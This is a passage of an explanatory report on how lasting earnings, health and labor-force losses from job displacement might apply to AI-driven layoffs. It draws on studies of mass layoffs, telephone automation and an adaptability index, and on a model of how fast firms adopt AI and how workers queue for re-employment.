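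Estimates from different countries are even harder to compare, because research teams use different methods. Published estimates of the loss for France alone run from 16% to 36%. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2022) applied one method to payroll records from seven European countries. Five years after a mass layoff, earnings were about 10% lower in Denmark and Sweden and about 30% lower in Italy, Spain and Portugal. France's losses were close to those in Denmark and Sweden, and Austria's were between the two groups. Requiring the comparison workers to stay with one employer, as in the Pennsylvania and Washington studies, could double the estimated losses.

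Most of the gap between northern and southern Europe comes from people who don't work again. In southern Europe, displaced workers were 20 percentage points more likely than similar workers to be without a job five years later. In Sweden, Denmark and France, the difference was about 5 points.

A wider comparison by Barreto, Fluchtmann and colleagues for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found larger losses. Over the six years after a mass layoff, workers from low-emission industries earned 29% less on average, and workers from high-emission industries earned 36% less. The comparison covered layoffs in 14 countries between 2005 and 2013, according to Statistics Canada (2025), which took part.

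National rules may explain some of the variation. Fernandez Guerrico and Tojerow (2026) followed Belgian men who lost their jobs before and after the Wage Norm, a reform that replaced a more flexible system of setting pay. Men who lost their jobs before the reform earned 19% less on average over the next ten years. For those who lost them afterward, the average loss was about 10%, and it had shrunk to roughly 5% by the tenth year. Losses measured in one country and decade are therefore an unreliable guide to losses in another, even if employers have the same reasons for the layoffs.

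### Why pay stays low

In standard economic models of unemployment, a worker who loses a job searches for a while, finds another and earns roughly what they earned before. Davis and von Wachter found that the losses these models predict are around a tenth of the real ones. A richer model, in which people restart in worse jobs and work their way back up, still produced less than a quarter of the real losses.

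Washington State's data are unusually useful because its employers report hours as well as pay. In the quarter after displacement, workers earned about half as much as before, and roughly three-quarters of the drop came from working fewer hours. Most of those hours came back, but hourly pay fell at once and was still about 11% lower after five years. By then, lower hourly pay accounted for 70% of the lost earnings.

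Lachowska and colleagues split the fall in hourly pay into three parts:

fall in hourly pay = lost employer premium + lost match + direct effect of displacement

An employer premium is what a firm pays all its workers above the going rate for similar workers elsewhere. Economists can estimate it from people who change jobs, since workers tend to get a raise when they join a high-premium firm and take a pay cut when they leave one. The match is the extra that one worker earns at one firm beyond what the worker's general earning power and the firm's premium would predict, perhaps because the worker's skills happen to suit that employer. The direct effect is the rest of the earnings loss, such as the part due to lost seniority or other employers' suspicion of someone who was laid off.

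The lost match accounted for 57% of the fall in hourly pay, the direct effect for 26% and the lost premium for only 17%. About 70% of the displaced workers went to employers at least as generous as their old ones and still took a pay cut. Lost premiums explain more of the fall in Europe. Bertheau and colleagues attribute from 35% of the fall in daily pay (in Spain) to nearly all of it (in Portugal) to lost employer premiums. Researchers studying Germany also attribute almost all of it to premiums. Lachowska and her coauthors speculate that Germany's formal vocational training gives workers skills that any employer in the trade can use, so they lose less when a match ends.

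Lost occupational skill seems the cause most relevant to AI, but the evidence for it here is indirect. In Pennsylvania, displaced manufacturing workers who found jobs in the same narrow industry earned 17% less after five years, those who moved to a different manufacturing industry earned 19% less, and those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. This pattern fits the idea that skills carry over to similar work and lose their value elsewhere. But the workers who left may have been the ones no factory would hire. Factories also paid well because of unions, so leaving them could lower a worker's pay regardless of skill. Even workers who stayed in their own industry lost 17%, so changing fields can't be the whole explanation.

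People who recover also tend to move early. Among the West German workers Hanushek and colleagues studied, those with small losses changed firms, occupations and regions soon after their employer closed. Those with catastrophic losses moved less at first but then changed jobs repeatedly, and made about as many switches in the end. This could mean that moving quickly helps, or that people with better options both move sooner and earn more.

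Evidence from the US and West Germany conflicts on how typical the average loss is. In West Germany, a few very large losses pull the average above the typical loss, as the previous section described. Davis and von Wachter report that in the US the median worker's loss is about as large as the average and lasts longer. If AI layoffs in the US resemble earlier ones, most long-tenured workers who are laid off would lose about the average amount.

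### Health

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to national death records up to 2006. Men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s died at up to twice the rate of comparable men in the years right after the layoff, and at a higher rate throughout the 20 years of follow-up. If the difference lasted for the rest of their lives, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. The absolute numbers are small at these ages. If 4 in 1,000 such men would normally die in a given year, doubling the rate means 4 more deaths per 1,000.

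Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case, because Pennsylvania's recession and pay losses were unusually severe. But the result isn't limited to places like that. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on work and well-being, describes a study of plant closures in which displaced workers' death rate was 79% higher in the year of displacement and still 11% higher 20 years later. These workers were also more likely to die by suicide, in traffic accidents or from alcohol-related disease.

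Krolikowski's objection applies here too, since most studies of health after job loss, including Sullivan and von Wachter's, compare displaced workers with people who never lost a job. He names a Swedish study as an exception, and Davis and von Wachter list it among those that found higher mortality in the years after displacement. Sweden has universal health care. The early rise in deaths therefore seems well supported, but the size of the increase after 20 years is less certain.

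Job loss may also harm workers' children. Davis and von Wachter cite research finding that children do worse at school when a parent loses a job, and that sons earn less as adults when their fathers' earnings fall permanently. Estimates that count only lost pay leave out these harms.

### Workers displaced in 2023–25

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed recently displaced workers in January 2026, too soon to know how they will fare over 20 years. Of the 7.4 million people displaced in the previous three years, 3.3 million had held their jobs for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the survey two years earlier. In January 2026, 66.1% of these long-tenured workers had jobs again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labor force.

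The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported that about 49% of displaced workers back in full-time work earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in January 2024. Its *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* counts 1.94 million people who had lost full-time jobs and found new work. Of these, 1.59 million were full-time employees again, and 1.34 million of those reported their previous earnings. In this last group, 656,000 (49%) earned at least as much as before, and 369,000 (27%) earned at least 20% less.

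The 49% leaves out everyone who was jobless, self-employed or working part-time. Only about a quarter of long-tenured workers who lost full-time jobs were back in full-time employment at their old pay or better, assuming that they found new work at the overall 66.1% rate and that those who didn't report their old pay fared as well as those who did.

Displaced workers fared worse during the 2008 financial crisis than before it. In January 2008, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 55% of displaced workers back in full-time jobs matched their old pay, and 25% earned at least 20% less than before. In January 2010, Davis and von Wachter report, 49% of long-tenured displaced workers had a job, and 36% of those earned at least 20% less than before.

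The survey probably understates the losses because it has no comparison group, so it doesn't count the raises workers would have received if they had kept their jobs. It also doesn't identify AI layoffs, because the Bureau doesn't record AI as a reason for displacement.

### Six and a half weeks of pay

Suppose that Goldman's forecast is right, 9% of workers lose their jobs to AI, and each of them loses 1.4 years of pay. Spread over everyone, the loss is

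0.09 × 1.4 = 0.126 years of pay per worker

The loss falls entirely on 9% of workers, about 15 million people, who each lose nearly 17 months' pay. Together they lose 21 million years of pay. Averaged across all workers, the loss is about six and a half weeks' pay each, or a little more than three days' pay a year over ten years.

The 1.4 figure may be too high for AI layoffs. It comes from men with at least three years at fairly large firms that were shrinking fast, a group that made up only about a third of male workers aged 50 or under in the industries studied. More than half of the people displaced in 2023–25 had held their jobs for less than three years, and such workers usually lose less. Davis and von Wachter chose these layoffs because they were likely to be serious, and write that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little hardship. Office workers may do better than factory workers.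 In Pennsylvania, displaced workers from finance, insurance and real estate were only 3.5% behind after five years.

A smaller figure is easy to justify. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, and Davis and von Wachter estimate a loss of 1.06 years of earnings for layoffs that happen when unemployment is below 5%. Cutting that by a quarter to allow for their strict comparison group gives 0.8 years. Lachowska and her coauthors also calculate 0.8 years from an earlier study of displaced workers in Connecticut, though only over the first six years.

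As a rough check, Levy Yeyati calculates from the Bureau's surveys that displaced workers who find new jobs keep 95% of their old pay if they are young, 92% in their prime working years and 74% if they are older, or about 89% on average. Someone who spends three months out of work and then earns 11% less for five years loses a little over 0.7 years of pay.

If each displaced worker loses 0.8 years' pay, or nearly ten months, the average loss over all workers is 0.072 years' pay, or less than four weeks. A recession would increase the loss. At 2.8 years' pay per displaced worker, the average over all workers is 13 weeks' pay.

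AI layoffs could also hurt workers more than earlier layoffs did. An accountant whose firm fails can look for work at another firm, but if AI has cut the demand for accountants everywhere, she may have to leave the occupation, just as some Pennsylvania workers had to leave manufacturing. Whatever the size of the loss, if 9% of workers bear all of it, their average loss is about eleven times the average for all workers.

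## Which workers lose most when technology takes their job

If AI pushes people out of their occupations as well as their jobs, it should harm them more than an ordinary layoff would. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs, tested this in April 2026 by studying how people fared after losing jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking.

### Forty years of career records

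Mei and Rindels used the National Longitudinal Surveys, which interview the same Americans repeatedly over their lives. They followed more than 20,000 people, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most and classed people who lost jobs in those occupations as technology-displaced. That group could therefore include a typist who lost her job because her law firm went bankrupt.

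Over the ten years after a job loss, the inflation-adjusted earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Roughly half of the 10-point gap therefore seems to come from losing a job at all, and the rest from losing it in a shrinking occupation.

The 10-point figure may be too high because, as Krolikowski argued, people who never lose a job are an unusually fortunate comparison group. The 5-point figure avoids this problem by comparing only people who lost jobs. But it may partly reflect the kind of people who work in shrinking occupations, whose pay might have lagged even if they had kept their jobs.

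Economists call lasting damage of this kind scarring. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3% more. The other workers' pay cut was negligible. These losses are much smaller than the ones Davis and von Wachter measured, probably because those researchers counted only long-tenured men. But the extra loss from a shrinking occupation did not fade and was still 5 points after ten years.

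Mei and Rindels trace it to the jobs these workers took next, which tended to be more routine and to involve less analysis and less interaction with people. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) summarizes a similar finding by Neffke and his coauthors. Displaced workers who moved into more demanding occupations caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less demanding ones never did.

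A recession added about three weeks of unemployment to the gap between technology-displaced workers and other displaced workers. It also raised their chances of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labor force by 5 percentage points each.

Retraining seems to have helped a little. People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 points more wage growth over the next decade, a fifth of the 10-point gap. They were also 10 points less likely to become unemployed again, which may have mattered more to them. Some of the difference probably arises because people with savings, energy and a clear plan are more likely to enroll and would have done better anyway.

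Besides losing pay, people who lost jobs to technology between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. At any given age, they were also less likely to be married than people who had never lost a job.

### What new jobs in the old occupation require

Workers who lose jobs in shrinking occupations may fare badly for reasons that have little to do with technology. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured technological change more directly, using nearly all online job advertisements. According to their plain-language summary of the same name, they tracked how much more often employers in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007. They matched this to the federal survey of displaced workers, which records people's occupations before and after job loss. Workers who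 lost jobs in the occupations where these requirements had risen fastest took the largest pay cuts. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

They explain this with a simple model in which a worker who keeps her job can go on doing it the old way. If she loses it for any reason, she may lack the skills that new jobs in her occupation require, and would then have to take lower-paid work elsewhere.

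Suppose the old job paid 1. A displaced worker who has the new skills gets a job paying 1 + γ, and one who lacks them ends up in another occupation at 1 − η. If a share π of displaced workers lack the skills, then

average pay after displacement = π(1 − η) + (1 − π)(1 + γ)

Displaced workers lose on average whenever π is greater than γ/(γ + η). If the new jobs pay 10% more and the fallback pays 30% less, the threshold is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If 40% of workers lack the skills, the average loss is 6%, because 60% of displaced workers gain 10% and the other 40% lose 30%. The real data fit this account, since workers who left the exposed occupations had the larger losses.

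These losses are hard to see in statistics on employment and average pay. Braxton and Taska (2022) found, in their online appendix, that occupations with fast-rising computer requirements neither grew nor shrank on average between 2007 and 2017, and that average pay in them rose faster than elsewhere. These occupations included many in engineering, business and finance, and they tended to employ older and better-educated people, as many of the occupations most exposed to AI do.

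The 45% may not apply to AI, though. Computers raised the level of skill employers asked for, whereas AI might lower it in some occupations, as satellite navigation did for taxi drivers. A displaced worker could then easily return to her old occupation, but many newcomers could also enter it, which would probably lower her pay.

### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, replaced most of them with dial telephones and mechanical switches. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and old newspapers to work out when each city changed over.

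Local managers decided when to convert telephone exchanges to dial service, so similar places converted years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes and cut the number of young operators in a city by 50–80%. Nationally, dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchanges converted in 1978. A national average would have shown a gradual decline in operator jobs, even though the losses in each city were sudden.

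Because cities automated at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare incumbents, the women who were already operators when automation arrived, with operators in cities that hadn't yet converted. Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that people had posted on a genealogy website. They traced about 27,000 operators for ten years and matched them with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

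A changeover made existing operators 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Women over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Existing operators of any age who were still working tended to be in occupations that typically paid about 5% less, and they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures understate the harm to women who wanted a career as an operator, because turnover ran as high as 40% a year and the averages include many women who would have left soon anyway.

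A 1933 government survey found that, of 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a while and now earned less.

After a city converted, women aged 16–25 were on average as likely to have jobs as women that age had been before. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, often in businesses that had never employed anyone in those jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in their wages, although the data are too thin to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

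Total employment looked untouched because the people in each age group changed. The women aged 16–25 in the 1930 census were a new group, many of whom had gone straight into offices. Most of the operators who had lost their jobs in 1922 were by then in their late twenties or older. Feigenbaum and Gross needed the family trees to find these same women again and see their losses.

The recovery also depended on other employers wanting to hire. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and in those that relied most on manufacturing, employment among young women did fall after the switch to dial telephones. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that most automation today will probably take longer than that switch, giving future workers more time to choose other careers. But many would-be operators found work in offices, and office and administrative jobs are now more exposed to AI than any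 other major group of occupations. If AI shrinks those jobs, young people will need another growing line of work.

### Age, education and pay

In Mei and Rindels's data, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as other technology-displaced workers. They changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical jobs, where new technology made them more useful. Workers with less time in their old jobs also did better. Manning and Aguirre cite other research that found larger losses among older displaced workers, who in one study lost more than twice as much pay as younger ones.

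This is encouraging for new graduates who have jobs and worry about AI, though such comparisons leave out people who never get hired. But Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, found no such protection for the young. They used the text of patents to judge which technologies could take over an occupation's routine tasks, and linked these to Social Security earnings records for 1978–2016. Workers exposed to a new labor-saving technology lost earnings in offices as well as factories, with or without a college degree. The size of the loss barely varied with a worker's age or with whether the worker earned more than colleagues in similar jobs.

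The two findings can both be right. Mei and Rindels measured what happens to people after they lose a job, while Kogan and colleagues averaged over everyone in an exposed job, including those who kept it. If young workers lose half as much as older workers from each displacement but are displaced twice as often, the average loss will be the same for both groups. A forecaster would need both the displacement rate and the loss per displacement to know how young workers are doing.

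Kogan and colleagues also found that technologies designed to help workers can hurt some of them. When a new technology improved the non-routine part of an occupation, employment and total pay in the occupation rose, and newcomers earned more. But people already doing the job earned less, especially white-collar, older and highly paid workers, presumably because the technology made their existing skills less valuable. It seems plausible that AI could have the same effect in fields such as programming, making the field grow while cutting the earnings of its most experienced people.

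Studies also disagree about how education affects these losses. Manning and Aguirre cite one estimate that college graduates lose 20% of their wages after displacement and high school dropouts lose 3%, possibly because graduates have more skills tied to one firm. They also cite a Swedish study that found smaller losses among better-educated workers. A large percentage loss is easier to bear on a high salary.

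The clearest evidence that low-paid workers lose more comes from the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the US in the 1990s and 2000s, which the Economic Innovation Group (2026) has used as a guide to what AI might do. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song, 2014) tracked people who worked in manufacturing in 1991 from that year to 2007. In the industries most exposed to imports, workers who started out with low wages lost the most. They often moved to other manufacturing jobs, where they were again exposed to import competition. Well-paid workers could change employers with little loss of earnings, and those who left a firm were more likely to leave manufacturing.

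Workers can lose without being displaced if automation removes the better jobs they would have moved up to. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used 18 million résumés to estimate what people in each occupation could expect to earn over their careers, including the chance of moving to a better-paid occupation. Each additional industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered these expected earnings by about 1.5%, or $3,360. A third of the decline came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, and the rest from lower wages. People with 6 to 20 years' experience lost most, and college graduates lost about as much as everyone else. A displacement rate would not capture these losses. The effects were concentrated in manufacturing areas, so they may be a poor guide to the effects of AI.

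### A score for the capacity to adapt

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, who work at GovAI, a research center on AI policy, combined several of these factors into one score. Their index estimates how well the typical worker in each of 356 occupations, covering 96% of the US workforce, could cope with losing a job. It has four parts:

- savings, measured as the occupation's median wealth after leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts such as credit card balances
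- skill transferability, or how closely the occupation's skills and tasks match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing
- density, or how many jobs per square mile there are in the places where these workers live
- age, measured as the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score

Since dollars and ages can't be added together, Manning and Aguirre convert each part into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the occupation differs from the average. They then take a simple average:

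raw score = (z for savings + z for skills + z for density − z for age) / 4

Finally, they turn the raw scores into a ranking from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means the typical worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of US workers.

They compare this with a standard measure of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a large language model could help someone do in half the time or less. On average, the more exposed occupations have more capacity to adapt (the correlation is about 0.5). Among the quarter of workers with the highest exposure, 37.1 million people, the split is:

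| Capacity to adapt | Workers | Share of the highly exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the national median | 26.5 million | 71% |
| Between the bottom quarter and the median | 4.5 million | 12% |
| Bottom quarter | 6.1 million | 16% |

Among workers highly exposed to AI, marketing managers, web designers and financial analysts score near the top in ability to cope with losing their jobs. Accountants, programmers and financial advisers have good savings but only middling scores, because their skills are specialized or they tend to be older.

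The 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations. More than 80% are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) or medical secretaries (0.8 million). The other occupations include payroll clerks, court clerks and insurance sales agents. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 86% of the 6.1 million are women in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a version of the research for the Brookings Institution.

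The cutoff at the bottom quarter is arbitrary. Receptionists, translators, insurance claims clerks and tax preparers score just above it, at around 0.3. Including them would add 1.3 million people.

Equal weights are arbitrary too, although clerical workers remained the vulnerable group in every version of the index that Manning and Aguirre tried. A bigger problem is the role of savings, which have the strongest correlation with exposure of the index's four parts (0.59), followed by density (0.43). The correlation for skill transferability is much weaker (0.23). Savings let people pay the rent and search for longer, but most of the research that Manning and Aguirre review finds little or no effect on the pay of the next job. So a financial analyst with a high score may get through six months of unemployment comfortably and still earn less for years.

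### Do the workers most exposed to AI recover well?

Optimists can reasonably argue that the losses from earlier layoffs, which often hit factory workers in small towns, are too pessimistic a guide to AI. AI mostly affects educated people in cities, who have lost about half as much as others when technology took their jobs, and 71% of the most exposed workers have above-average capacity to adapt.

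For most exposed workers this is probably right. If Goldman's 15 million displacements fell evenly on the 37.1 million most exposed workers, about 10.7 million would hit people with above-average capacity to adapt and 2.5 million would hit people in the bottom quarter. The bottom quarter would be 16% of the displaced, and if each of them lost twice as much pay as each of the other displaced workers, they would bear 28% of the lost pay. Most of the harm would still fall on people who are relatively well placed, because there are so many of them.

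Employers may not spread the job losses evenly. Administrative support jobs have an average exposure of about 0.53, compared with 0.40 for professional and managerial jobs, and much of the work is routine, which firms have tended to automate first. If half of the 6.1 million clerks and secretaries lost their jobs, they would make up a fifth of Goldman's 15 million displaced workers. Their displacement rate would be 50%, compared with a national average of 9%.

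Occupation averages also hide vulnerable people within the well-placed group. Manning and colleagues compare two computer network architects, whose occupation scores 0.99. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries, and the other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Losing a job would probably harm the older one far more, but both have the same score.

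Another weakness of the index, which applies to everyone in it, is that most of the evidence behind it comes from local layoffs, after which displaced workers could look for similar work at other employers. Manning and colleagues warn that this evidence may be a poor guide if AI affects related occupations all at once. A secretary's skills transfer well to reception, payroll and insurance claims, but these jobs are also among the most exposed. She might find work in one of them quickly and lose it again two years later, much as low-paid factory workers did during the China shock.

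## Why the speed of adoption changes the harm

A secretary who has to move from one shrinking occupation to the next needs time between moves. If employers automate secretarial work, reception and payroll over fifteen years, she may retrain twice or reach retirement first. If they automate all three in four years, she will compete for the remaining jobs with everyone else who has just lost their job. Both cases could have the same total job losses and the same yearly average over the fifteen years.

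Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Argentina, built his model to isolate the effect of adoption speed. He fixes how much work AI eventually takes over and changes only how quickly employers adopt it.

### From an adoption curve to yearly job losses

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly as firms copy each other, and then slowly again as the last holdouts come round. Plotted over time, the share of eventual adoption reached so far makes an S shape, which economists call the adoption curve. Levy Yeyati uses a standard equation for it, the logistic. If a is the share of eventual adoption reached so far, then

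growth in a per year = κ × a × (1 − a)

The constant κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets the speed. Growth is slow when a is near 0, because there are few users to copy, and slow again when a is near 1, because few firms are left to adopt. Starting from 10% adoption, the solution is

a = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−κt))

where t is the number of years from now and e is about 2.718. Adoption then takes 4.39/κ years to climb from 10% to 90%. Levy Yeyati compares a slow path (κ = 0.3), which takes 14.6 years, with a fast one (κ = 1), which takes 4.4.

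He assumes that AI will eventually automate 35% of labor tasks, and that each worker's worth of automated tasks displaces one worker. Employers have already done 10% of this, so another 31.5% of the workforce will lose their jobs at either speed. The displacement rate at any moment is the growth in adoption times 35%:

displacement rate = 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

The product a × (1 − a) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when adoption is half complete. Displacement therefore peaks at a rate of 0.35 × κ/4, or 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one. The table gives the share of the workforce displaced in each period.

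| Years from now | Slow path | Fast path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 8.1% | 29.5% |
| 6–10 | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| 11–15 | 7.6% | under 0.1% |
| 16–30 | 3.1% | under 0.1% |
| Average per year over 30 years | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Highest yearly rate | 2.6% | 8.75% |

The thirty-year average of 1.05% a year is calculated here by dividing 31.5% by 30. Levy Yeyati does not report this average. With a US labor force of 170.7 million, job losses peak at 4.5 million a year on the slow path and 15 million a year on the fast path, as many as Goldman expects AI to displace in a decade.

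Total displacement in Levy Yeyati's model is three and a half times that in Goldman's forecast, mainly because he counts one displaced worker for every worker's worth of automated tasks, whereas Goldman's displacement figure is far below its exposure figure. The annual rates are close, at 1.05% and 0.9%, only because his covers thirty years instead of ten.

### A queue for new jobs

Displaced workers who have to change occupations need instructors, training places, licenses and help with moving, and an economy can't expand all of these at once. Levy Yeyati defines an economy's adjustment capacity as the most people it can retrain and re-employ in a year. His reference case sets this at 2.625% of the workforce, equal to the slow path's peak. For the US, that would be about 4.5 million people a year.

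Workers who lose their jobs join a queue, and the number who leave it each year for a new job is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

where U is the number waiting and Z is the capacity. When hardly anyone is waiting, people finish at a rate of 1.26 a year, so the average wait is about nine and a half months. Levy Yeyati takes this rate from the records of a federal training program, counting how soon displaced workers completed a course and then had a job. People who enroll in such programs are a selected group, so he treats the rate as a rough anchor for timing.

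The wait grows with the queue. If the number of people waiting equals one year's capacity, the system runs at about 72% of capacity and the average wait is 17 months. If the number waiting equals three years' capacity, the system runs at nearly full capacity and the average wait is about three years.

On the fast path, 20.7% of the workforce has lost a job by the end of the third year, and the economy can have found new work for at most 7.9%. At least 12.8%, or 22 million people in the US, must still be waiting or have given up. On the slow path, only 4.0% have lost a job by then. Job losses on the slow path never exceed the maximum number of people the economy can re-employ in a year, but the queue of people waiting for work still grows around the peak, because the economy reaches that maximum only when many people are waiting.

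Workers who get through the queue then enter the same occupations at around the same time, which lowers wages there. In the model, once 10% of the whole workforce has moved into these occupations, pay there is about 9% lower. Levy Yeyati assumes that automation elsewhere doesn't raise demand for these workers, which is pessimistic. If cheaper legal services led firms to hire more sales staff, for example, wages would fall less.

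A long wait followed by lower pay makes leaving the labor force more attractive. In the model, people in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave on public support, such as disability insurance for a 45-year-old or early retirement for a 62-year-old. They take it if they value it more than staying in the queue.

With the reference capacity, 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force permanently on the slow path and 26% on the fast one. In the US labor force, that difference would be nearly 10 million people. If capacity is half as large, the shares rise to 24% on the slow path and 45% on the fast one.

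The 8% is an input to the model, which Levy Yeyati set to match the share of displaced workers who had dropped out in the government's January 2024 survey. That share was about 4% among those under 35 and 18% among those aged 55 to 67. He used data on long-term unemployed Americans in 2007–11 to estimate how much more often people would drop out if their prospects worsened. About 9% of that group stopped looking for work each month, and ten extra weeks of unemployment benefits cut that rate by half a percentage point.

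The 26% therefore depends on a long extrapolation. Levy Yeyati uses eligible people's response to ten extra weeks of benefits, worth about four weeks' pay by his formula, to predict what people would do when facing a wait of several years. The 8% may also be inaccurate, since the survey can include people who found a job and then left it.

*Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati's companion paper (2026), suggests that an aging workforce would make fast adoption more harmful. In its model, older displaced workers give up more readily and are less likely to finish retraining, and the share of young people among the displaced shrinks over time.

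### What one more layoff costs everyone else

In the model, one additional displacement at the slow path's peak costs the displaced worker 1.22 years of average earnings. It also costs the other people in the queue a combined 1.29 years, or about $95,000 at the average pay Levy Yeyati uses, because each waits a little longer and a few more give up. Doubling the capacity cuts the cost to others to 0.31 years, and halving it raises the cost to 1.85.

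Blank and Maghzian estimate from real layoffs that each extra job lost costs other workers $17,000 a year, which would add up to $95,000 in under six years. This agreement with Levy Yeyati's figure is only loosely reassuring, because most of the losses Blank and Maghzian estimate fall on people who kept their jobs but got smaller raises, and Levy Yeyati's figure excludes them.

If the same worker loses the same job five years after the peak instead of at the peak, the cost to others falls from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.46, partly because the queue has shortened and partly because Levy Yeyati discounts later losses. Including the worker's own loss, the total falls from 2.51 years of earnings to 1.22. So an employer that gains less than 1.3 years of average earnings by automating a job at the peak, instead of waiting five years, does more harm than good. But if the employer bears none of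 the workers' losses, it will automate at the peak for any gain at all.

The same reasoning suggests that training more people might not help if there are too few jobs for them. Levy Yeyati cites a randomized experiment by Crépon and colleagues (2013), in which job-search help for some people made it harder for others to find work. Those job seekers were competing for vacancies rather than training places. If vacancies limit how many people an economy can re-employ, spending on courses would mostly change who waits for a job.

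### When faster adoption is worth it

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. The fast path yields the equivalent of about six more years of the full productivity gain than the slow path, before discounting. Levy Yeyati calculates how large that gain would have to be to make up for the extra harm to displaced workers, using two measures. Market output counts all the production lost while people wait or after they leave the labor force. Welfare counts the same losses but subtracts the value of free time for people who have left, which he sets at 58% of the earnings they lose.

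In the reference case, the fast path breaks even on welfare if AI's remaining gains would raise output per worker by 7.2%, and on market output if they would raise it by 12.0%. People leaving the labor force account for about 8 of the 12 points, and time spent waiting accounts for nearly 4. The thresholds vary with capacity.

| People the US could retrain and re-employ per year | Gain needed, welfare | Gain needed, market output |
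| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.0 million | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 4.5 million (reference case) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 2.2 million | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 1.1 million | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.75 million | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again in the last two rows because hardly anyone can get retrained. Many people give up at either speed, so faster adoption adds less harm.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the productivity gain. One, based on workers' reports of time saved, is only 1.4%, which is too small to justify the fast path in any row of the table. The other two, from the OECD, are about 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. On the welfare measure, the 9.4% gain justifies the fast path at every capacity in the table, but the 4.1% gain does so only at the largest. On market output, even the 9.4% gain is too small in the reference case.

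Goldman's 15% would justify the fast path on both measures in the reference case. The comparison is rough because Levy Yeyati's figure is net of the technology's cost and counts only future gains. But productivity optimists have a good case that faster adoption is better overall when the economy has plenty of room to retrain people.

Neither measure gives displaced workers any extra weight, though, so the fast path can pass both tests while they end up much worse off.

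### The assumptions that matter most

Nobody has measured the capacity. Levy Yeyati says he assumes both it and the shape of the curve linking the queue to the number of people who find work. The federal program whose records he used trained about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, less than 1% of the reference capacity. But most people who lose a job find another without any program, and his capacity is meant to include them. The US already has about 2.5 million displaced workers a year to absorb without AI, so it can clearly handle more than 37,000. How many it could handle beyond those 2.5 million is unknown.

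If capacity grew by 5% a year from the reference level, the welfare threshold would fall from 7.2% to 6.5%. The improvement is limited because most of the fast path's job losses come in the first four years, before the growth has added much capacity.

At the reference capacity, two other assumptions change the welfare threshold most: the eventual amount of automation and the value of time out of work. If AI automates 25% of tasks instead of 35%, the threshold is 3.8%, and if it automates 45%, the threshold is 9.9%. Valuing time out of work at 30% of lost earnings instead of 58% raises the threshold to 9.5%, and valuing it at 72% lowers it to 6.1%. The 58% comes from an experiment with unemployed job applicants, who may value free time differently from a 50-year-old who has given up looking for work. The strength of people's response to worse prospects, which rested on that long extrapolation,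 hardly affects the threshold. Making the response much weaker or stronger gives 7.1–7.4%.

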